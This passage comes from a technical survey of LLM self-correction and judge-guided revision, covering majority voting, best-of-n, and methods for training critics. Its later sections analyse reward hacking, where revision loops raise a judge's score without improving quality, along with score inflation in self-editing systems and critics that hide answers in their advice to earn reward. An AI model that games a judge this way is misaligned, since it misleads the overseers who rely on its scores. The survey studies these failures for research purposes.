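3. Compute the evidence that the new draft is correct, *E* = (*N* + 1) · *L* / (*L* + Σ *L*ᵢ).
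4. Accept the draft if *E* is at least *T*/*α*, where *T* is the maximum number of rounds and *α* is the error rate that the user will tolerate. Otherwise, continue.

If the new draft is wrong, it is one more wrong draft alongside the *N* old ones. The *N* + 1 ratios, each divided by their total, add up to 1, so the new draft's share averages 1/(*N* + 1) and *E* averages 1. A positive quantity that averages 1 reaches *T*/*α* with probability at most *α*/*T*. Over *T* rounds, the chances of a wrong acceptance add up to at most *α*. The rounds need not be independent, so this bound holds even if the solver adapts to the judge.

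This standard is hard to meet. With five rounds and a tolerated error rate of 10%, *E* must reach 50. Suppose there are 199 past wrong drafts whose ratios average 1. A score that is 50 times as common among correct drafts as among wrong ones gives *E* = 40, which is too low. A score that is 100 times as common gives 67, which is enough. In the earlier example, a single pass from the judge is only four times as common among correct drafts, so it would never be enough.

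Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can lower the threshold without exceeding *α*. In a simulation where the judge's scores became steadily more misleading over 50 rounds, the calibrated method wrongly accepted 8.2% of the time against a target of 10%. Each repetition used 600 labelled runs. The researchers also applied the method to protein design, with a structure predictor that needs little compute as the judge and AlphaFold 3 as the ground truth, but did not test it on language model reasoning.

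The guarantee uses *α* to limit the share of all runs that end in a wrong acceptance, rather than the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If *α* is 10% and the loop accepts an answer in only 20% of runs, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong. The new run must also come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so changing the solver, the judge or the prompt, or moving to harder problems, would require new labelled runs.

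## Whether judge-guided revision beats other uses of the same computation

Answering a problem and then doing three rounds of critique and revision takes seven model calls, one for the first answer and two for each round. Even if the last answer is better than the first, seven separate attempts at the problem might have helped more.

The usual way to combine separate attempts is a majority vote. Suppose a solver has a 60% chance of solving a problem. The majority of seven independent attempts is right 71% of the time, even in the worst case, where all the wrong attempts give the same answer. If three rounds of revision raised the solver's chance from 60% to 68%, revision would still do worse than the vote. But if the solver had only a 40% chance, voting would lower it to 29% in the same worst case. For proofs and essays, which a program cannot compare, the alternative is best-of-*n*, in which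 a judge picks one of *n* separate answers.

### What makes a comparison fair

Researchers can compare methods using equal numbers of answers, equal numbers of tokens or equal amounts of arithmetic, and the choice affects the result. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts every token that a method writes, including its critiques, and compares the method with a majority vote that writes as many. This favours methods that reread their own work, because the count leaves out the computation that reading takes. To pick the best of eight answers, a model reads 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each token it writes, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for a majority vote.

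A fair comparison must also give both methods the same information. The program must not use the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, because that answer wouldn't be available for a new problem. The first prompt must also be as good as the later ones. Otherwise, the gain from revision may come only from instructions that the solver should have had from the start.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates three questions that earlier work had often confused: whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answer is better than other methods would produce. A system that searches the web only while revising might produce better final answers than other methods, but its improvement over the first draft is weak evidence on the second question,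 because it could have searched before writing the draft. Running code is a fairer source of feedback, since there is nothing to run until the solver has written a program.

### How the early gains disappeared

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated earlier experiments that had used the correct answer to determine when to stop revising. They then withheld the correct answer, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its response. They used GSM8K, multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The table shows the percentage of correct answers with at most two rounds of revision.

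| Model and test | First answer | Correct answer decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss. The largest gain, on CommonSenseQA, required hardly any reasoning. Each question has five options, so a solver that guessed at random among the untried options, and stopped when it was right, would correct half of its wrong answers in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%.

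Changing the wording of the request for feedback did not restore the gains. With three wordings, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds of self-correction.

Huang and colleagues also found unequal budgets in work on debate, where several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Three copies of ChatGPT reached 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, slightly above the 82.5% from a majority vote over three answers. But the debate used nine answers, and a majority vote over nine reached 88.2%.

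A weak first prompt explained another gain. In Self-Refine, revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that required writing text containing a list of given words. Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt. The output then scored 81.8 after a single call, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work published up to May 2024 and concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that models can correct themselves on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback or large-scale training, so the survey identifies poor feedback as the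 main obstacle. Whether revision beats strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation remained open because few studies had compared them.

### Ten judges and eight solvers

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with a benchmark called JETTS. The benchmark pairs ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters with eight solvers in about the same size range. The tasks come from eight datasets in mathematics, programming and instruction following.

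In the first part of the benchmark, the solver writes ten separate answers and the judge picks the best. In the second, the judge compares partial answers line by line and decides which ones the solver should continue. In the third, the solver writes one answer and revises it up to nine times using the judge's critiques, and the judge then picks from all the versions. Only six of the judges could write critiques, so the others have no score for revision.

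The benchmark measures the judge's choices by

*h* = (*p*judge − *p*greedy) / (*p*best − *p*greedy),

where *p*judge is the accuracy of the answers that the judge picks and *p*best is the accuracy of a perfect choice. The greedy answer is the one the solver writes when it always takes the most likely next token. A judge with a negative *h* does worse than no judge at all.

For revision, the score is the smaller of two ratios, the accuracy after revision divided by *p*greedy and the same accuracy divided by *p*judge from the first part. It is above 1 only if revision is more accurate than both greedy answering and the judge's selection. For example, if greedy answers are right 60% of the time, the judge's picks from ten answers are right 66% of the time and revised answers are right 63% of the time, the ratios are 1.05 and 0.95. The score is then 0.95.

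| Judge | Choosing among ten answers (*h*) | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 0.996 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 |

No judge's revision score reached 1. These scores don't reliably show which judge writes the best critiques, because a judge that chooses well raises the standard its own revisions must beat. Themis, for example, has the highest revision score but the lowest score for choosing. The scores also use the smaller of two ratios, so chance alone pulls the average slightly below 1. Even so, Zhou and colleagues found no collection of tasks on which revision clearly beat both alternatives.

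The revision loops were often short, and the revised answers were usually very similar to the first one. Even a perfect choice among the revisions was less accurate than a perfect choice among ten separate answers. When Llama 3.1 8B was the solver, the judge picked the unrevised answer more often than any other version.

The researchers read more than 100 revisions and found that critiques often concerned style. Some judges gave high scores to wrong answers that were easy to follow. Others criticized the presentation of correct answers, and the solver sometimes responded by changing those answers to wrong ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, judges gave a 4 or 5 to many of the ten answers, and the most lenient judges gave all ten the same high score. Depending on how a program broke these ties, the result could range from very poor to nearly perfect.

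Majority voting was hard to beat even when the judge only had to choose among candidate solutions. On GSM8K, two judges with 70 billion parameters did clearly better than a vote, but only for the weaker solvers. On the harder MATH problems, one judge did clearly better. For code, the programs the judges chose were on average worse than the one the solver produced with greedy decoding, and judges that were larger relative to the solver did no better.

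JETTS compares methods at the same maximum number of answers, not the same amount of computation. A loop that stopped early used fewer than ten answers, but it also needed critiques. The judges are also small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about critiques from the strongest models of 2026.

### Grading a critique by its correction

Revision looks better when a benchmark compares it with the original answer. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) had 17 models critique and correct about 3,800 answers from other models. It graded each critique by whether its verdict on the answer was right. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people read such critiques and found that about a third of those with the right verdict were of low quality.

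Tang and colleagues grade a critique by whether it leads to a correct answer. The same model writes the critique and the corrected answer. They tested six models on eight collections of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the models critiqued their own answers, five lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points of accuracy on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, the only reasoning model, gained 3.3.

Most of this gain came from two collections on which o1-mini's first answers were surprisingly bad. On college mathematics, revision raised its score from 20.1% to 44.1%, but the other models had scored 40% to 46% with their first answers. On ARC, a set of school science questions, its score rose from 68.1% to 87.5%, but the other models had started at 87% to 94%. o1-mini's first answers may have failed for some simple reason, such as their format. On the other six collections, revision lowered its score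 by an average of 2.9 points.

Tang and colleagues had six models correct other models' answers, half of which were right by design. All six improved on this 50% starting accuracy, by 5.1 to 15.6 points. But only o1-mini and Mistral Large did better by correcting answers than by solving the same problems directly. GPT-4o, for example, scored 55.1% when it corrected answers and 58.6% when it solved the problems itself.

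CriticBench also found that correcting existing answers was little or no better than answering the questions directly. GPT-4's corrections raised the accuracy of a set of answers from 48.4% to 70.0%, but GPT-4 scored 74.3% when it answered the questions itself. Even when it revised only the wrong answers, accuracy reached just 74.8%. With GPT-3.5, accuracy was 61.2% after correcting only the wrong answers and 62.7% when answering directly.

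### Refining against resampling

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues reported in *Refining Over Resampling* (August 2026) that revision beat both majority voting and best-of-*n*. Their model writes eight answers and revises each over four rounds. In each round, it extends or rewrites the solution, critiques it and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final answers then decides the result. The table shows the average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems. For best-of-8, a separate model with 32 billion parameters scored the answers.

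| Solver | Vote over 8 answers | Best of 8 | Vote after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 42.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 15.0 | 25.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 23.3 | 24.9 |

All three methods start with eight answers, but revision then adds 12 calls per answer, making 104 calls compared with eight for the vote. Bilal and colleagues state that they did not equalize total computation. If a vote over eight answers uses about eight times as much computation as a single greedy answer, their figures imply that revision used between 6 and 34 times as much as the vote. The ratio was largest for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which also had the largest gain.

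Critiques account for little of that gain. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a vote, 55.6% with the method without critiques, and 58.0% with the full method. The vote's score may also have been unusually low. In Mirzaei's experiments, a plain vote over eight answers from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 58.0% on a sample of 150 of these problems. Mirzaei used a version trained to follow instructions, which may explain the difference.

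The researchers' example of a successful critique has a flaw too. The problem asks for an angle, and the solver gives the correct answer of 28° from the first round on. In the second round, its reasoning is faulty. The critique rightly objects but proposes the equation 124 + *x* + 90 = 180, which would make the angle −34°. The solver ignores this equation and finds a better argument.

Two months later, *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, tested revision at equal computation. Its method revises each answer until a revision reproduces it exactly, then uses the remaining computation for new answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method matched majority voting on three of five sets of mathematics problems and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. It worked best when it stopped revising early enough to write new answers. Without them,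 its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.6% to 81.5%. Splitting each revision into a critique and a correction lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.5 points and made no clear difference on the other sets. In the August experiments, the critique was an additional call, so its small benefit may have come partly from the extra computation.

Mirzaei's comparison covers older methods, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons with equal numbers of generated tokens, no method reliably beat a majority vote, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 66.7% of the problems in a single attempt of about 540 tokens. Three rounds of Self-Refine increased the total to about 2,600 tokens but still solved 66.7%, while a majority vote using the same number of tokens solved 73.0%.

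Best-of-*n* also did worse than voting when the solver was its own judge. Mirzaei had each model pick the best of its eight answers, then took a vote over the same eight. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% by picking and 69.3% by voting. The smallest model picked the first answer in the list about three quarters of the time. For the largest model, the gap was only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, so untrained judging may do as well as voting in bigger models.

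### Why separate attempts do better

Better models have not clearly reversed the result. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared up to eight revisions with the same number of separate answers, using Gemini 2.5 and several open reasoning models. Separate answers did better on AIME problems and programming. On AIME, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix the problems in its previous response.

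Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for why separate answers outperform revision. The first was that separate answers benefit from a vote, while a revision loop returns only its last answer. But voting over the revisions did not close the gap, and neither did always choosing the best one. The second was that earlier answers make the prompt too long. But Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of programming problems when 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code came before each one, and 62.2% without the added code.

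The evidence favoured the third explanation, that a solver explores less when it sees its earlier answer. The revisions resembled each other more than separate answers did, and models thought much less before writing them. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B made the same false claim about sums of cubes in its seventh and eighth answers and gave 147 both times, when the correct answer was 735. The shorter thinking also meant that revisions used less computation, so a comparison at equal tokens would favour revision more than this one did.

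In tests by Lee and colleagues, unaided revision also changed the scores of commercial reasoning models by only −0.8 to 2.6 points, although the models had plenty of room to improve (GPT-5 scored only 29.1%).

To beat majority voting, revision has to repair enough answers to make up for the extra votes that the same computation could have produced. In the October experiments, Bilal and colleagues measured net repair, which is the share of revisions that turn a wrong answer right minus the share that turn a right answer wrong. Their method beat majority voting by 1.3 points on average when net repair was above 0.25%, but trailed it by 8.7 points when net repair was negative. The correlation between net repair and the method's advantage over voting was 0.76.

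Some of the apparent repairs only corrected the format of the answer. In two tests with Google's Gemma 4, revision beat voting by 7.0 and 14.5 points because only about 40% of the first answers were in the required format, compared with nearly all of the revised ones. A better first prompt might have achieved the same. Format corrections could also explain some of the gains of o1-mini in RealCritic and of the smallest model in the August experiments.

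Revision has a better chance when the solver receives reliable feedback on its errors, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the programming experiment by Yen and colleagues. Gu and colleagues also gave their solvers error messages, but only from the example tests that came with each problem. Revision stopped once a program passed those tests, even if it was still wrong. Tests also helped when the solvers wrote separate programs instead, because the researchers picked the program that passed the most.

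Reliable verdicts may matter most when the model can make many attempts. *ReAPO* (2026) compares independent attempts at AIME problems with pairs of attempts, in which a small Qwen3 model tries again after a verifier has rejected its first answer. Independent attempts were slightly better when there were only a few, but the pairs needed only about 1,200 answers to match the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts. That rate counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so someone with a new problem would still need a way to find the right answer among more than a thousand.

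## Training judges by the revisions they produce

A program that checks answers against the ground truth cannot check whether a critique is good advice. DeepSeekMath-V2 trained a second judge to check critiques, which required mathematicians to mark examples. Giving the critique to the solver and checking its next attempt avoids this marking. If the revision is correct, the judge receives a reward, and training makes similar critiques more likely.

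### Learning to critique programs

Xie and colleagues used this reward to train CTRL, the programming critic whose gains shrank from round to round. Both the critic and the solver start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, but only the critic changes in training:

1. The researchers run each draft program and turn the result into a hint. If the program fails some tests, the hint gives a failed input with the expected and actual outputs. If it fails them all, the hint recommends advising a fresh start. The model uses the hint to write a critique but must not mention it.
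2. The model learns to write the same critiques from the problem and the program alone, without the hint.
3. The critic writes eight critiques of one program, and the solver revises the program once with each. A critique earns 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the eight rewards.

If two of the eight revisions pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two critiques that led to passing revisions get an advantage of about 1.7, and the other six get about −0.6.

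The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all programs, and the last is the percentage of correct drafts that revision broke.

| Feedback | Correct at the end | Fixed | Broken | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 23 |
| Raw test output | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 | 17 |
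| Self-critique with test output | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Critic after step 2 | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 38 |
| Critic after step 3 | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11 |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 | 11 |

The trained critic did as well without test results as an untrained critic did with them. Imitating good critiques in step 2 was not enough, because the critic's feedback led to more fixed programs but also more broken ones. Nearly two thirds of the improvement in step 3 came from breaking fewer correct programs.

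The gains were smaller elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 33.2% with the trained critic and to 32.1% with the untrained one. The share of programs that timed out also rose, from 10.5% to 16.6%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the revised programs were more comprehensive, but one of their examples suggests that the critic may have recommended slower methods. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The solver adds the two counts, so it counts substrings that meet both conditions twice. The critique identifies this overlap but recommends checking every substring with nested loops, although subtracting the overlap would be much faster.

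### Why the revision reward is not enough

The critic's verdict determines when the loop stops, but the revision reward trains that verdict only indirectly. The F1 score of CTRL's verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in step 2, where the hints revealed the test results. Step 3 raised it only to 69.1.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three rewards based on the solver's answers to GSM8K problems:

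- 1 if the revision is correct and 0 otherwise;
- the correctness of the revision minus the correctness of the draft;
- 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and 0 otherwise.

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. It broke fewer correct answers but hardly got better at repairing wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so it repaired more answers but kept breaking correct ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on either the correct drafts or the wrong ones and made them worse on the others.

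The reward affects how strict the critic should be. Suppose that the solver corrects 40% of the wrong answers that the critic rejects, makes 30% of the rejected correct answers wrong, and leaves accepted answers unchanged. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is wrong. Under the first reward, rejecting the draft gains 0.4*p* on average and loses 0.3(1 − *p*), so rejection raises the average reward when *p* is above 43%. The second reward gives the same threshold, because the amount it subtracts doesn't depend on the critique. The third subtracts only 0.2 when a correct answer becomes wrong, which lowers the threshold to 13%. A critic that estimates *p* better gets a higher average reward under all three, but the solver's unpredictable revisions make this signal weak.

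Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the draft is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it also receives a reward for a correct revision and a penalty for moving far from the first-stage model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after revision and of correct verdicts, with Qwen2.5-7B in both roles.

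| Critic | MATH, answers | MATH, verdicts | GSM8K, answers | GSM8K, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – |
| Trained by imitation only | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| CTRL's method | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

Both stages helped. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second.

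### Accurate verdicts with poor advice

A critic can also judge solutions accurately but give feedback that barely helps the solver. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. On AIME 2025, its verdicts were 80.6% accurate, up from 51.8% before this training, but its feedback raised the solver's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and its advice was often vague or just restated the problem. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) likewise treats a reward for the verdict alone as noisy, and reports that adding the share of correct revisions to the reward improved both critiques and solutions.

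RefCritic combines two rewards:

*R* = *R*verdict + *λ* · *R*revision.

*R*verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. *R*revision is the share of eight revisions that are correct, but it counts only when the draft is wrong and the critic rejects it. The table gives examples with *λ* = 1.

| Draft | Verdict | Correct revisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject | 6 of 8 | 1.75 |
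| Wrong | Reject | 1 of 8 | 1.125 |
| Wrong | Accept | – | 0 |
| Correct | Accept | – | 1 |
| Correct | Reject | Any number | 0 |

A false alarm earns nothing, even if the solver ignores it and keeps the right answer.

Because the revisions take a lot of compute, the researchers trained the critic with the verdict reward alone for 600 steps, then with both the verdict and revision rewards for another 300. The solver's accuracy on AIME 2025 after one revision was 18.5% after the first phase and 21.2% after the second. It was 19.6% when the second phase used only the verdict reward, so the revision reward accounts for only 1.6 of the 6.8 points gained. With a DeepSeek reasoning model in both roles, the second phase raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and a set of olympiad problems fell slightly.

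### Training the solver instead

Xi and colleagues compared Critique-RL with putting the same training effort into the solver, using Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. Reinforcement learning on the solver's own answers raised accuracy from 45.7% to 49.8%, and SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself, reached 56.5%. Adding the Critique-RL critic to the unchanged solver raised accuracy to 58.4%, more than the 56.8% from a majority vote over 12 answers by the solver trained on its own answers.

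However, the solver started out unusually weak. In Mirzaei's experiments, an instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 66.7% of a sample of MATH problems in one attempt. The critic may have been correcting errors that better ordinary training would have prevented. Its lead over SCoRe is also only 1.9 points.

A solver can also learn how to respond to criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) gives the solver feedback that randomly supports its answer, opposes it or is neutral, and bases the reward on the solver's answers before and after the feedback. A reward based only on the final answer does not distinguish correcting an error from being right all along, or abandoning a correct answer from failing a problem that was too hard.

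### Preferences instead of correct answers

For tasks without a single correct answer, another model can compare the revision with the draft. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison in a method called RCO. The critic writes four critiques of a draft, and the solver writes five revisions from each. Qwen2.5-72B compares every revision with the draft twice, in both orders. A critique's utility *U* is the share of its ten comparisons that the revisions win, with a tie counting as half a win. Seven wins, two ties and one loss give a utility of 0.8.

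Training moves the probability of each critique towards a target proportional to

*p*(*c*) · *e*^(*U*(*c*)/*β*),

where *p*(*c*) is its original probability and *β* controls how far the critic may change. If *β* is 0.5 and two critiques start out equally likely, one with a utility of 1 should become 2.7 times as likely as one with a utility of 0.5.

Yu and colleagues also trained critics on the critiques that Qwen2.5-72B preferred when it judged them without the revisions. For a Llama 3 critic with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K after revision was 58.1% before training, 60.8% after training on preferred critiques and 71.0% with RCO. On MATH, the figures were 25.4%, 21.9% and 32.3%, in the same order. Human raters preferred the critiques from preference training to those from two untrained models, but the resulting revisions were no better, which suggests that a critique can read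 well without helping the revision. The critic's own ability still mattered, since an untrained Llama 3 critic with 70 billion parameters outperformed the 8-billion-parameter critic trained with RCO, reaching 76.1% on GSM8K and 36.9% on MATH.

### Critics that learn alongside a solver

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that a frozen critic became less useful as the solver improved, and proposes updating both together. *CAFE* (2026) uses one model as both a search agent and its critic. It alternates between training the agent and training the critic on feedback from matched successful and failed attempts.

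In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an improvement comes from the critique itself, using creative writing and research reports rather than mathematics or code. Qwen3-8B revised drafts that averaged 72.33 out of 100 on a writing benchmark, and only the feedback varied.

| Feedback | Points gained |
|---|---|
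| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| A critique by an untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | 2.78 |

The solver achieved about a third of the largest gain without any critique, so a reward based only on the revision would also credit the critic for that third. Kim and colleagues therefore use a judge that reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the solver acts on it and whether that aspect improves. A critic trained only on the improvement of the revisions gained 2.11 points, and one trained only on the quality of the critiques gained 1.90. When choosing training examples, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) similarly keeps a critique only if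 the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant.

Kim and colleagues trained a critic and a solver alternately for three rounds. In each round, the critic trained on the current solver's revisions, and the solver learned to prefer its improved revisions to its drafts. A model scored the final solver's text at 76.72, compared with 75.96 when the critic and solver were each trained only once. The gain was small, but human raters preferred the text from alternating training for 36 of 49 prompts and the other text for five.

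### Trusting the critic where it agrees with the tests

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, also train a solver and a critic together, but they use the critic's scores to help train the solver. The solver writes a group of eight programs, and tests give each one a 1 or a 0. The critic writes a short diagnosis of each program and estimates its probability of passing. The advantage of program *i* is then

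*A*ᵢ + *α* · *ρ* · *S*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is the usual advantage from the tests, *S*ᵢ is the critic's score standardized in the same way, and *α* is 0.5. The factor *ρ* is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results within the group.

Suppose a group has four programs and only the first passes the tests. The critic gives them scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so *ρ* is 0.77. The tests alone give the first program an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Adding the critic's scores changes the advantages to 2.30, −0.44, −0.86 and −1.00, so training discourages the second program less than the last two. If the critic's scores were unrelated to the test results, *ρ* would be near zero and the scores would have almost no effect.

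This safeguard can miss a critic that separates passing programs from failing ones but ranks the failing ones badly, because *ρ* would hardly reflect the bad ranking. When every program fails, the correlation cannot be calculated, so the critic cannot supply the signal that the tests lack.

The critic learns to predict the test results, to score passing programs above failing ones and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout. Its training does not use revisions. With Qwen3-8B, the full method averaged 48.3% on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for reinforcement learning on test results alone. The full method's average fell to 46.0% when the critic's scores always had full weight and to 45.2% when training ignored them.

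Part of the gain comes from the answering procedure, in which the critic ranks eight programs, the system runs the best three, and the solver gets a critique and tries again if all three fail. Cao and He define their test runner in terms of the hidden tests and describe no separate tests for this loop. If the loop stops when a program passes the hidden tests, the system's scores are inflated, as the early self-correction results were.

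### Transfer to other solvers

A critic trained with one solver can also help a different solver, though usually less. CTRL's critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round of revision and 25.5% after five, while GPT-4o gained almost nothing from its own critiques. But on LiveCodeBench, training made the critic less useful to GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose from 32.3% to 33.4% with the trained critic, but to 35.4% with the same model before training.

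Kim and colleagues tested whether a critic trained for one solver can help another. They trained three critics, each for a different solver, and used each to help train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's writing score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, 2.75 with the critic trained for Qwen3-4B, and 2.29 with the critic trained for a small Llama model. Most of what a critic learns therefore seems to carry over to other solvers, at least in writing.

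Critique-RL's 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solver from 79.1% to 80.3% on 500 MATH problems. With a DeepSeek reasoning model as the solver, it raised accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, from 21.6% to 30.4%. A critic trained only by imitation raised TheoremQA accuracy almost as much, to 29.8%, even though only 24.4% of its verdicts were correct. This critic must have accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, so recognizing errors probably explains little of its gain. Having a second attempt or changing the format of the answer may explain more.

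### Giving away the answer

The revision reward is the same whether a critic explains an error or supplies the solution, so a critic that solves the problem and hides the answer in its advice can earn the full reward. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, and Tang and colleagues removed critiques that might leak the answer from RefCritic's first training examples. However, RefCritic's later rewards contain no penalty for leaks, so the critic could start leaking answers again.

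For code, a critique can be hard to distinguish from a solution. In one of CTRL's examples, numbers stand in a circle, and the input specifies whether each neighbouring pair is equal. The program must decide whether any such circle exists. The critique contains no code, but it gives a complete algorithm: group the positions that must be equal, check whether any pair that must differ falls in the same group, and answer accordingly.

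The results with GPT-4o are some evidence that CTRL's critic does more than pass on its own solutions. The model behind the critic solves only 7.9% of the CodeContests problems by itself, so its solutions would help only on problems that GPT-4o could not already solve. A better test would compare the revised answers with the critic's own answers to the same problems.

### The cost of training and use

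Training by revision takes a lot of compute because each critique needs at least one new answer. CTRL trained on 18,820 problems with four drafts of each, eight critiques of each draft and two passes through the data. That made about 1.2 million critiques, each followed by a revision and a test run. RefCritic's last 300 steps could require up to 2.5 million revisions. RCO used 8,000 drafts, with 160,000 revisions and 320,000 comparisons for each critic. Yu and colleagues found that using fewer critiques and revisions per draft made the critic only slightly worse.

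The critic also adds computation to every answer. During training, the average output of RefCritic's reasoning critic grew from about 3,000 to 8,000 tokens. The solver reached 56.3% accuracy on AIME 2025 after one revision with this critic, whereas a plain vote over eight answers reached 61.6%. The vote probably used more computation, so the comparison does not show which method is more efficient. The critic was more useful as a filter, raising the vote's accuracy to 65.2% when it first discarded the answers it judged wrong.

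## When the score rises and the quality does not

A revision loop optimizes the judge's score, even though it changes no weights. The solver revises the parts the judge criticizes, and the program keeps the draft with the highest score or stops once a draft reaches the pass mark. If the judge overrates some kinds of answer, the loop will tend to produce them, even if the solver has no information about the judge's weaknesses. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises this way while the quality stays the same or falls.

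Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares three ways of optimizing against a judge: training the model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting the text in its prompt. A revision loop does the last two. In one working system, a prompt edit raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit made the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

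Some score inflation is only luck. Suppose five drafts all deserve 6 out of 10, and the judge gives each one a 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. The highest of the five scores averages 6.9. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures this effect in systems that edit themselves and keep each edit that raises their score on a fixed set of tasks. The final score exceeded the accuracy on new tasks by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

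Scoring the winning draft a second time removes this kind of inflation. It doesn't help if the judge has a consistent bias, such as one toward confident explanations, because the judge will overrate the same draft again.

### Five rounds of essay editing

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had the same model edit and judge 23 personal essays from college applications for five rounds. The judge wrote feedback and gave scores from 1 to 10. Three people with a background in the humanities later scored each version using the same rubric. No rater saw more than one version of an essay, so raters could not favor later versions because they expected them to be better.

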